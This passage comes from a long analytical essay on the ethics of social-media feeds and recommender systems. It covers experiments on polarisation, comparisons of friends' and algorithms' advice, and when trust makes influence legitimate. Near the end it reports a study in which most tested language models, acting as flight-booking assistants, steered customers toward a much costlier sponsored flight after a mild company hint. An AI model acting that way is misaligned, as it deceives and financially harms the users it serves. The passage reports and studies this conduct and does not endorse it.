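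This complicates one premise of Klenk's argument, that an engagement-trained recommender selects whatever produces the most of the target behaviour. The premise still holds as a claim about what the software is trained to predict. But X's score counts replies and likes as well as time, and its predictions can be wrong, so critics shouldn't assume that a feed has found the most effective way to hold people's attention just because a company trained it to.

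Feeds can also affect what people write. In a 2014 study that *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* describes, Facebook employees and academics removed emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and negative ones from others'. The users' own posts shifted in the same direction as their feeds. Critics attacked the researchers for doing this without people's knowledge or consent, a complaint close to the covert influence account. The size of the effect matters little to that complaint. The study measured only the words people used, which are uncertain evidence of how they felt.

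### What people believe and want

Several large experiments on feeds found no effect on political attitudes. Academics working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 American election. In separate trials, they brought back the chronological feed, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The chronological feed did, however, change how much political content people saw and reduce how much they used the sites.

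But those interventions were broad, and a chronological feed removes some hostile posts while adding others. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostility directly. The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for seven days. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. About one post in ten had at least four of these features and counted as polarising. Some participants saw far fewer of these posts than usual and others saw more, and each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

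The main measure was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer polarising posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The researchers took this measurement the day after the trial, so it is weak evidence of how long the change lasts.

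The trial also provides some of the clearest evidence on distressing content. The extension occasionally placed a question in the feed about how angry or sad the person felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer polarising posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness than their controls, and those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people about their emotions after the trial, these differences were no longer significant. So a feed can make people angrier while they read it, which is the part of Alice's story that depends on mood. The trial lasted only a week, so it can't show the effects of using such a feed for years.

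Stray's team found a smaller effect over a longer period. Across the five altered feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Only two of the feeds had statistically significant effects. The one that moved insults down and compassion up reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party, mental health and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change.

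Researchers often compare such effects with the long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, a 1.5-degree reduction reverses two and a half years of increase. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 0.6 degrees is tiny on a 100-degree scale. I would put more weight on several trials, using different methods, having found small effects in the same direction.

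These two trials show that the choice of posts can cause changes in people's political feelings. They don't show that the platform's existing feed caused them to begin with, because the researchers chose the alternatives. X's own algorithm is the subject of Gauthier's trial, which found this:

| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched |
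|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Didn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's answers in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, while switching it off had almost none. The switching-off trial had about three times as many participants, so a small sample can't explain the lack of effect. After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along.

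Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm showed newcomers posts by conservative activists, and some newcomers followed those activists, whose posts would then keep appearing under either setting. To check this, the researchers looked at what the chronological feed would show each person at the end of the trial. It contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

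Another possible explanation is that people had chosen their original setting, and those who opt out of an algorithm may react to one differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for others, such as a strong wish to be in control. The trial was also too small to compare groups of users reliably, though the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed measurably.

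Still, this is good evidence that a feed in ordinary commercial use caused a preference shift, a change in what people want due to what they were shown. The trial doesn't show that the software had an incentive to influence anyone, since nothing in it suggests that X's score rises when users become more conservative. The shift may be a by-product of showing people posts that get reactions.

The finding more directly supports Benn and Lazar's worry about power over populations. A shift of five or six percentage points among new users of the algorithm would matter politically even if hardly any of them had been seriously wronged as individuals.

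### Why a few weeks can't settle it

Gauthier's result may also explain the earlier null findings. The Facebook and Instagram trials switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. If its main effect was to get them to follow certain accounts, a few weeks or months of chronological posts from those same accounts would not undo it. Leaving the platform cuts off those accounts too, and political polarisation fell in a 2018 experiment that had people deactivate Facebook.

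This kind of effect makes it hard for people to leave their old feed behind even when they want to. The *barrier to exit* measures roughly how much someone has to do before a system's recommendations catch up with a change in what they want. For a customer who has bought thrillers on Amazon for years and now wants to read history, it might be the number of history books she has to buy or rate before Amazon mostly recommends history. On X, it would include the work of finding and unfollowing accounts. A high barrier threatens autonomy even if the system never changes what anyone wants, because people keep getting recommendations based on wants they have given up.

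Short trials can also miss slow effects. Suppose a feed moves its users' opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. Over a seven-week trial, opinions would shift by less than 0.02, which is far too small to detect in a study the size of Gauthier's. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the movement would stop after two months and never matter, or continue for five years and add up to 0.6, which is larger than any effect on attitudes in these trials.

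This is especially relevant to party loyalty, because political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works. Stray's trial lasted longer than the others and still found only small effects. The researchers suspect that it captured the full response, because in the industry's experience users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. That may be true of clicking and scrolling, but beliefs could well change more slowly.

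Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. One of Nature's referees noted that Brady's planned trial could detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations on attitudes, whereas a study of more than 17,000 people had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06. A null result from Brady's smaller trial would therefore not have ruled out an effect of that size.

Trials that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one also miss how ranking changes what people post, and running them for longer wouldn't fix this. If Alice's friends have learned that party photographs get likes, they will take more of them, and she will see them in a chronological feed too. Comparing the feeds doesn't reveal this effect because it is present in both. To measure it, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole network and watch what people began to post.

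Stray and colleagues expect that their feeds would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. This prediction is plausible, but writers might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores highly, and post many expressions of compassion that they don't mean.

None of this shows that slow or indirect effects exist. No experiment likely to be run could refute a critic who dismisses every null result because the study was too short, and that should make us suspicious of the criticism. The evidence rules out the idea that a few weeks with a different feed will transform most people's politics, but it doesn't rule out moderate effects that build up over years, which would matter most for assessing Graff's view.

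### Whether people approve

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with the chronological one. For each tweet, Milli's participants said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. So there is a measured gap between engagement and stated preference, but it is mainly about politics, and it doesn't support the claim that people would be better off with a chronological feed in general.

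The researchers also estimated what would happen if the feed followed people's answers. From the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for each person, they picked the ten that person valued most. These tweets made readers happier and less angry. They also contained less political hostility, but nearly all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. People were still content to read attacks on the other side. With so few tweets to choose from, this is weak evidence about a full feed, though it does suggest that a feed people endorse could still be one-sided.

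Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, and measured the correlation between each person's ranking of values and the ranking in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

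Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted slightly conflicted with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study. Participants thought the promoted posts slightly matched their values, so they were unaware of the mismatch, or at least of its size.

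Likes and reposts matched people's values well, but replies matched them poorly, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that people often reply to things they object to. X at the time gave a reply much more weight than a like, so if someone argued with a post, the system may have shown them more like it, and they may then have argued with those too. This explanation fits Brown's point that a feed can't detect people's reasons for what they do. But it rests on only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the team says it still needs a causal test.

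The study also does not measure approval, because agreement between a post's values and the reader's is only a rough guide to second-order desires. Someone who values kindness may reasonably want to read about a war, and someone may enjoy an argument and be glad of it afterwards.

Users can also like a feed less even when it has better effects. Stray's altered feeds slightly reduced polarisation, but users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feed with added news did well on polarisation but was among the worst for user experience. The Bluesky trial was more encouraging. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern's business school, its third feed gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies, regardless of what they said. Northwestern University reports that people with this feed saw less toxic content and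 enjoyed the platform just as much.

Surveys on recommendation in general are less informative. Before writing the DSA, its law on online platforms, the European Union asked the public whether they could find out why they had received a recommendation. In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) counted 583 answers that they couldn't get enough information and 58 that they could, at least in part. Many respondents called recommendations creepy, frightening or manipulative. The respondents had chosen to answer an official consultation, so they probably cared about the subject more than most people. Their answers therefore don't show how common these feelings are, but they do show that some users find recommendation opaque, which matters for the covert influence account.

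We can learn more from the experiments about whether people like what a feed shows them than about whether they accept its effects on them. Gauthier's team asked participants about their political views, their use of X and their satisfaction with life. It would also have been useful to tell those who had switched to the algorithm that it tends to shift people's opinions, and ask whether they minded. But their answers would be hard to interpret, for the same reason as Bob's after he became a conspiracy theorist.

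### What an experiment can't decide

Even an experiment that covered a whole country for ten years, with full access to the software and honest answers to every question, could not settle whether the feed had manipulated people. It would show exactly how much the feed had changed them, but accounts of manipulation differ on which facts matter.

In Piccardi's trial, showing people more hostile posts cooled their feelings towards the other party by about as much as showing them fewer warmed those feelings. Few people would call the two feeds about equally manipulative, as they would be if the size of an effect determined whether it was manipulation. Their reasons will depend on their view of manipulation. A defender of the trickery account might say that hostile posts give a distorted picture of the other party and that removing them corrects it. A defender of the covert influence account might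 worry about both feeds if a platform introduced either without telling anyone.

Stray and colleagues looked for feeds that would reduce polarisation. Under Klenk's indifference account, if a platform adopted such a feed only because it had that effect, and would have used soothing music instead if that worked equally well, it would be manipulating its users, however good the outcome. A platform that chose the feed because it gave people better reasons for their opinions of each other would not be manipulating them, even if both platforms showed the same posts and got the same results in a trial.

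Experiments can still settle particular premises. To test whether a feed's influence is hidden, researchers could, for example, tell some users how the feed works and see whether the effect shrinks. Asking people whether they noticed anything is less reliable. In Piccardi's trial, 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience, but this figure includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice. Carroll and colleagues also warn that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say it did.

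## How does an algorithm's recommendation differ from a friend's or an expert's?

In both versions of Graff's story, Alice is in the same restless mood and hears about the same concert, yet only the advertisement bothers people. Part of the reason may be who is influencing her. We hold people to different standards depending on who they are to us, and even good advice that would be welcome from a friend can be impertinent from a stranger.

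### Clams and cholesterol

Emma Duncan's *I Thought We Were Friends!* (2025), a philosophy paper on influence between friends, compares a stranger's advice with a friend's. If a stranger in a restaurant tells you, unasked, to try the steamed clams instead of the deep-fried mussels because the place is famous for its clams, nobody would mind. But if the stranger recommends the clams because they are better for your cholesterol, you could fairly answer, "What do you care about my cholesterol?" That answer would be rude to a close friend who gave the same reason, and she might even be failing you if she said nothing.

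Duncan explains the difference through three features of friendship.

The first is care, which gives a friend *standing* to advise, meaning that the matter is sufficiently their business for them to step in. A stranger might sincerely worry about your health and still lack standing, because the relationship has to license the care. Different relationships license different amounts of care. A tutor's care centres on a pupil's academic performance, and covers the pupil's self-esteem only as far as it affects that performance, whereas a friend's care covers your well-being as a whole.

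Friends are also vulnerable to each other, which strengthens their duty to avoid harm. Duncan imagines Phelipé, who has recently committed to putting his education first. He has studied hard for a test the next day and wants to take a break at a party. His friend Alex reminds him of all the times he has stayed out too late and predicts that he will do it again. Alex has the standing to say this and good evidence for it. But Phelipé gives special weight to how a friend sees him, so he may conclude that he can't keep his commitments. Duncan thinks Alex should instead tell Phelipé how much the commitment matters and help him leave the party on time.

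Finally, trust makes people more likely to take advice. We often follow friends who aren't experts because we trust them to know enough and to have our interests at heart. We may follow a professional for their expertise alone, relying on them without trusting them. But bad advice can do more damage when it comes from a friend whose advice we readily take, so Duncan thinks trust calls for extra caution.

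### From friends to feeds

Duncan writes about people who influence each other by giving good reasons, and mentions only in a footnote that the framework might also apply to manipulation and nudges. Applying it to a feed therefore extends it, slightly awkwardly, because feeds rarely give reasons. They mostly influence people by making some items easier to find and notice, which is why *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) treats recommendations as nudges.

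Suppose a food delivery app puts a seafood restaurant at the top of Alice's screen because she has ordered clams before. That is like the stranger praising the house speciality. Now suppose the app does it because her orders and searches suggest a heart condition. Many people would find this creepy, even if the clams were good for her. But Alice couldn't object, because the screen looks the same in both cases. The stranger had to mention her cholesterol, so she could tell him it was none of his business.

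Users can give software a wider remit. If Alice had joined a diet service and entered her cholesterol level, she would have asked for this kind of advice, and the service's role would be something like the tutor's. Sharely's remit presumably includes showing her what her friends are doing, and perhaps what's on nearby, but it's much harder to believe that it includes working out when she is in the mood to spend money.

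The biggest difference concerns vulnerability. Brandon can hurt Alice because they are close, but their closeness also gives him a reason not to. A company that can detect when teenagers feel useless has some of a friend's power to hurt them, without the affection that usually restrains a friend. Duncan's rule about avoiding foreseeable harm applies to anyone who influences other people, so not being a friend doesn't exempt a company.

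### Five advisers

Besides friends, we take advice from people who are paid to give it or who have never met us. The table describes typical cases.

| | Friend | Doctor | Paid salesperson | Newspaper editor | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the person | Broad but patchy | Medical history and what the patient says | What the customer lets slip | Readers in general | Detailed records of behaviour, with few of the reasons behind it |
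| Whose interest comes first | Usually yours | The patient's, by professional duty | The seller's | A mixture of the readers' and the owner's | The company's, which often needs you to be satisfied |
| Reasons given | Usually | Yes, since the patient has to consent | Those that help the sale | Rarely, for the choice of stories | None, or a line such as "because you watched" |
| Ability to answer questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a bias | Slowly, through letters and corrections | Very little, unless it includes a chatbot |
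| Accountability | You can complain, or end the friendship | Licensing and malpractice law | Refunds and consumer law | A named person, corrections and libel law | Mostly through regulators and courts, since users rarely know whom to blame |
| Reciprocity | Each advises the other | Little | A trade | Little | Users supply data and attention in return for the service |
| Scale | A few people | One patient at a time | One customer at a time | Many readers, who all see the same front page | Up to billions of users, who each see something different |

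Almost every entry in the last column has a human precedent. Salespeople profit from what you choose, editors choose material for strangers without explaining why, and doctors hold intimate information about people who know little about them. A commercial feed is unusual because it combines a salesperson's financial interest with intimate data and a reach greater than any editor's.

Each human adviser is also subject to some check that the feed lacks. Doctors have a professional duty to put the patient first. Customers generally realise that a salesperson wants to sell them something. An editor's readers can all look at the same front page and argue about it, but Alice has no standard edition to compare her timeline with.

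The inability to answer questions also matters in practice. *Investigating Characteristics of Media Recommendation Solicitation in r/ifyoulikeblank* (2024) examined a Reddit forum where people ask for films, music and other media similar to what they already enjoy. Askers and recommenders sometimes went back and forth, adding restrictions and refining the suggestions, and other users argued about whether an item fitted the request. A user of an ordinary feed can press "not interested" but can't explain that she loves the band and is declining only because she has to get up at six. A chatbot can take that into account, so this difference may not last.

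### Are friends really any better?

A defender of feeds could say that this comparison makes friends seem more selfless than they are. Brandon may want to get rid of a spare ticket, or may not want to go alone.

In *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing*, Sharma and Cosley (2014) found evidence that friends' recommendations reflect their own tastes. They recruited 87 pairs of Facebook friends and showed both friends in each pair the same list of films. Each friend rated as many films as they wished from 0.5 to 5 and could recommend any of them to the other. People tended to recommend films they liked themselves, rating them 4.19 on average, while the friends who received the recommendations rated them 3.88. One participant admitted that people sometimes recommend things "to show how cool we are".

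The friends also did no better than a crude algorithm based on what the 20 Facebook friends most similar to the recipient had liked. Recipients rated their friends' picks 3.96 and the algorithm's 3.84, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Making sense of recommendations*, by Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, recommender systems predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did, even though you would expect friends to have the advantage with humour.

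The defender could add that much algorithmic advice is human advice. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) describes a classic form of collaborative filtering as choosing advisers whose taste is close to yours. Your best adviser on wine might be an unknown amateur on another continent rather than a famous critic. On this view, a recommender acts like a huge circle of acquaintances, filtered to those who share your taste.

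This is a good argument about predicting taste, though it has limits even there. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site that had asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members later watched and rated 551 of these films. Their guesses correlated at 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. When the researchers added the guesses to all the information the recommenders had, the prediction error (mean squared error) fell by 26%. People may have seen a trailer or heard a friend praise the film, and ratings data don't record that.

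The algorithms did about as well as the members on old films with many ratings. The trained algorithms also did about as well at ranking one person's films. The 551 films came from 26,020 guesses, so the result covers only the small share that people later watched and rated. Still, it suggests that even when software predicts your taste better than your friends can, it may not predict it as well as you can.

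Friends also seem to notice things that aren't in the data. When Sharma and Cosley's participants chose from a list the algorithm had made for the recipient, their picks scored 4.28, against 3.86 for the algorithm's recommendations. This result is based on only 42 ratings of friends' picks, but it makes sense that a friend would be good at weeding out an algorithm's mistakes.

The more serious problem for the defender is that predicting taste only makes a feed as good as the stranger who praises the clams, without a friend's concern for how things turn out. Knowing a person better makes an adviser more helpful if the adviser cares about them, but more dangerous otherwise. If Brandon learned that Alice had set aside her evenings for French, he would have a reason to stop inviting her out, even if he knew she would say yes. Sharely could use the same information to find the evening when she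 was most likely to give in.

Friends' biases are also easier to correct for. Alice probably knows that Brandon recommends every band he has ever seen, and her other friends have different obsessions. A bias in Sharely's objective skews recommendations in the same direction for all its users, who may never find out about it.

The defender is right that these objections don't apply to algorithms as such. MovieLens, for example, exists to give people useful suggestions and doesn't sell or host films. It is arguably more like a well-informed friend than a salesman on commission is.

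### Is showing something the same as recommending it?

So far "recommendation" has covered everything from a friend's advice to a post's position on a screen, but these may be different kinds of act. The philosopher Michael Barnes argued in a 2023 seminar that platforms are morally responsible for the harm their recommendations cause, according to *Speech Acts on Social Media*, a summary of the talk by the research group MINT. One of his reasons was that recommending is a *speech act* (something you do by saying something, such as promising or warning) that carries the recommender's values.

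The claim is easy to accept when the recommendation comes from a film critic. The critic supplies the standard for what makes a film worth watching, and to recommend a film is to present it as meeting some such standard. This is why "I recommend this film, but it isn't worth watching" sounds like a contradiction.

Showing an item, even in first place, isn't always recommending it. "This film is at the top of the list, but it isn't worth watching" makes sense, since the list might be alphabetical. The legal term "recommender system" doesn't require a recommendation of the kind a critic makes. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which includes systems that merely determine "the relative order or prominence of information displayed". Read literally, this definition could include a chronological feed.

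People seem to respond differently to having something recommended than to just being shown it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with over 1,000 MovieLens users. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films the site would have ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. For films in the second, it only asked users what they expected to think of them, which brought the films to their attention without recommending them. It did neither with films in the third.

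| Treatment of the film | Approximate chance that the user watched it |
|---|---|
| Neither asked about nor recommended | 1.2% |
| Asked about only | 1.4% |
| Eligible for recommendation | 3.0% |

Recommendations also moved people's expectations towards MovieLens's predictions, mainly for films they had been unsure about. So users seem to have treated a recommendation as information about the film, much as they would treat a critic's opinion. But people visit MovieLens to get recommendations, and the site shows them a predicted rating. Someone scrolling through a social media feed may not think anyone is giving an opinion.

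A feed like X's falls somewhere in between. The name "For You" suggests that the company has judged the posts to suit the reader, but a post may rank highly because the software predicts an angry reply. If the company is recommending that post, it is endorsing something it has not assessed. If it is only placing the post on a page, the name is misleading. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) criticises the usual account, in which recommenders estimate people's preferences to find good items for them, and argues that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

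Barnes's point about values may hold even if ranking isn't a speech act, because a feed still reflects the platform's choice of weights.

Responsibility needn't depend on speech acts either. *The Ethics of Social Media* argues that platforms have an especially strict duty not to amplify users' wrongful speech, because doing so makes them complicit in it. Someone who holds a microphone up to a person making threats is partly responsible for what the crowd hears, even if they don't endorse it. But this argument applies only to wrongful speech, and Alice's friends' party photographs are not wrongful. To criticise what Sharely did with them, we need an objection to the arrangement itself, such as Graff's charge of negligence.

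Treating a ranking as speech can help platforms. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) defends algorithmic curation as "editorial discretion" protected by the US Constitution. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, replies that platforms' editorial work differs significantly from a traditional editor's. One plausible difference is that an editor may put a famine on the front page because readers ought to know about it, even if a celebrity divorce would sell more copies.

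### Do people mind who is recommending?

Experiments often find that people react no differently to a friend's recommendation than to an algorithm's, though we might expect them to if the differences between advisers matter so much.

Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post about digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to simulate dead people. The post either had no label or was attributed to an online friend, to an algorithm, or to an algorithm that had picked it because it was "most read". Participants then estimated how common and how socially acceptable it was to discuss the subject or act on it. The label made no detectable difference, and explained at most about 0.2% of the variation in their answers. People who thought highly of algorithms didn't respond differently either.

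This is weak evidence about friendship, though. The friend was imaginary and unnamed, and participants saw only one post, on an unfamiliar subject. They also barely registered the label. When asked whether social contacts had recommended the post, the friend group averaged only 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, which was higher than the other groups but still on the "disagree" side. Nothing in the experiment resembled Brandon, who knows Alice and will be with her at the show if the band is bad.

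Other studies of labels have had similar results. Geber and Stahel cite a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 121 experiments, which found no clear difference in influence between humans and AI systems. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People changed their minds by similar amounts under either label.

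People's stated preferences are less consistent. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). The aversion varied with context, was changing fast, and often came from how researchers had designed their studies.

Two other meta-analyses offer possible explanations for the variation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes one by Jackson Lu and colleagues that covered 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only when they thought both that it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't call for personal treatment. They liked it for detecting fraud, but not for therapy or job interviews. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises the second, which found that people preferred human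 advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they were only judging its quality. Their preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally.

This may help explain why people who say they prefer human advice still spend hours on feeds. Each item matters very little, most scrolling doesn't feel like taking advice, and nobody asked Alice whether she wanted an algorithm to plan her Saturday night.

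Preferences may also change with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The study found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other humans. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how these attitudes would have developed without one. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was more than whether it had personal information about them. Lu's account might lead you to expect that information to give a chatbot a big advantage, because relationship advice is so personal.

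## When does trust make a recommendation legitimate?

Alice trusts Brandon, so she would probably go to a concert he recommended without asking how he had picked the band. Many people take suggestions from feeds and chatbots just as readily. If her trust permits Brandon to influence her without explaining himself, a platform could argue that its users' trust permits it to do the same.

### Kant's neighbours and the climber's rope

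Relying on something means counting on it to work. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated how trust differs from reliance using the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. For Baier, trusting people means leaving yourself open to harm from them while expecting them to show you good will, so they betray you if they don't.

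By this standard, Alice can rely on Sharely's network but can't sensibly trust it, because software has no good will. She could trust only the people at Telos.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that we can also have in objects. We trust something in this way when we rely on it and stop questioning whether it is reliable. A climber with no other way down may rely on a doubtful rope, but she doesn't trust it if she keeps wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen thinks we can even feel betrayed by a rope or a phone that never cared about us, because we had let it work almost as a part of ourselves.

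This account fits feeds better than Baier's does. Alice looks at her timeline and takes it to show what her friends are doing, without asking what it leaves out. She might tell a pollster that she distrusts Telos and still not question the timeline when she reads it.

Neither kind of trust guarantees that the trusted party deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which one person gives, from trustworthiness, which the other party has or lacks. Her examples include the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and, if anything, trusted too much. She therefore rejects the common aim of increasing trust in general, and argues that people should trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. So even if a survey showed that most users trust a feed, we still wouldn't know whether it deserves their trust.

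### What trust permits

Trust can make unexplained influence acceptable. Suppose Alice asks Brandon to book something for Saturday and keep it a surprise. He gives her no reasons and she checks nothing, but nobody would call this manipulation. Patients do much the same when they let a doctor choose between two drugs. Anyone who insisted on checking every piece of advice would lose most of the benefit of other people's knowledge. This applies even more to feeds, since a recommender would be useless to a user who had to review all 1,500 candidate posts.

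Trust does not by itself make a recommendation legitimate. If it did, a fraud would be more legitimate the more convincing it was. People who trust a source enough to stop checking it are easier to exploit, which is why con artists work hard to win trust.

Trust is better understood as conditional permission. Alice lets Brandon choose the show because she assumes he will choose with her in mind. If a promoter secretly pays Brandon $20 for each person he brings, Brandon has gone beyond what she allowed, even if she still trusts him and the show is excellent.

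People often give trust before anyone has earned it, and that trust can permit what they expect to happen. Parents may leave a teenager alone in the house for a weekend partly in the hope that their trust will make her responsible. They know they are taking a gamble, and she has their permission to stay there but not to hold a party. Unearned trust can't legitimise influence that the person giving it doesn't expect and wouldn't have accepted, which is the kind a platform would most need trust to excuse.

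### Do users need to know the reasons?

Users need less trust in a recommendation if they can judge the reasons for it. Marius Bartmann, in a chapter of Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins's *Recommender Systems* (2023), argues that people can reason with a recommendation only if they can identify the standard behind it. He starts from the philosopher Richard Hare's point that calling something good implies that certain features make it good. When a car dealer says "take this one", the customer can't do much with the advice without knowing whether the car is good because it is fast, uses little fuel, or earns the dealer a large commission.

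Most on-screen explanations fail this test. The label "Because you watched", followed by a film's title, doesn't specify whether the recommended film has the same genre, director or lead actor. Bartmann also considers a recipe app that notices a user's taste for unhealthy food and quietly highlights healthier dishes. The user eats better and feels better without knowing why. He counts this as manipulation, but thinks it wouldn't be if the app told the user what it was doing. He sees a danger of self-alienation, in which people no longer know why they made their decisions.

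Bartmann argues that even if people can judge an item for themselves, for example by reading the first pages of a recommended book, a different filter would have given them different books to judge. This is a good reason to tell people how a system selects items, but his requirement still seems too strict. Alice doesn't know what Brandon likes about the band he has picked for Saturday, but she knows that she is going because he knows her and has good taste.

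A high position in a list might give people a similar reason. Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that well-designed nudges don't bypass reasoning, because they present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to them. On this view, first place in a feed could work as an implicit assurance that the item is worth seeing. But the assurance is only as good as the ranking method. If Sharely puts a post first because it will get clicks, Alice may be responding sensibly to a misleading signal. She needs to know what the software is designed to achieve and whether she can depend on it, but not every feature it used.

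Five conditions might make that dependence reasonable: competence, loyalty, disclosed motives, consent and later approval.

### Competence

An adviser should be good at the job, but with much advice nobody can check the answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how well a language model's recommendation holds up when the question changes. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot whether she should learn French with an app or at an evening class. There are four tests:

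1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the two options.
3. Add a detail, such as that she has only twenty minutes a day.
4. Ask about a wider or related case, such as learning Spanish.

If the answer changes in either of the first two tests, Alice has no warrant for relying on it. If it first changes in the third, she has conditional warrant, because the answer depends on details she hasn't given. If it first changes in the fourth, she has basic warrant, and if it doesn't change in any of them, she has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc applied the method to 100 choices. For all seven models they tested, people who were asked separately tended to agree more on the recommendations with stronger warrant, and the link was statistically significant for six.

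A chatbot that reverses its advice when Alice swaps the options fails the condition, and she shouldn't rely on it even if its owner means well. But competence isn't enough, since Sharely's network is competent at getting clicks. If the evening class were paying the chatbot's owner, a model that recommended the class to everyone, for every language, could pass all four tests, because a steady bias can produce answers as stable as those from good judgement.

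### Loyalty

A loyal adviser puts your interests ahead of their own. A pharmacist is loyal if she makes more money on a branded drug but tells you the cheaper version works just as well. She can still make a living from the shop.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave language models a similar choice by setting them up as flight-booking assistants. They instructed the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but worded this as a suggestion rather than a requirement. Each customer had two options, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average they recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

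The models varied widely, with Grok 4.1 Fast recommending the sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended it less often, but two of OpenAI's models usually recommended it more. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. Still, a mild hint from the company was often enough to override the customer's interest in a cheaper ticket.

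Loyalty matters when an adviser encourages people to stop checking the advice. A car dealer doesn't have to be loyal, because customers generally know to be wary. Loyalty also isn't enough to make a recommendation legitimate, since the recipe app serves the user's interests without her knowledge.

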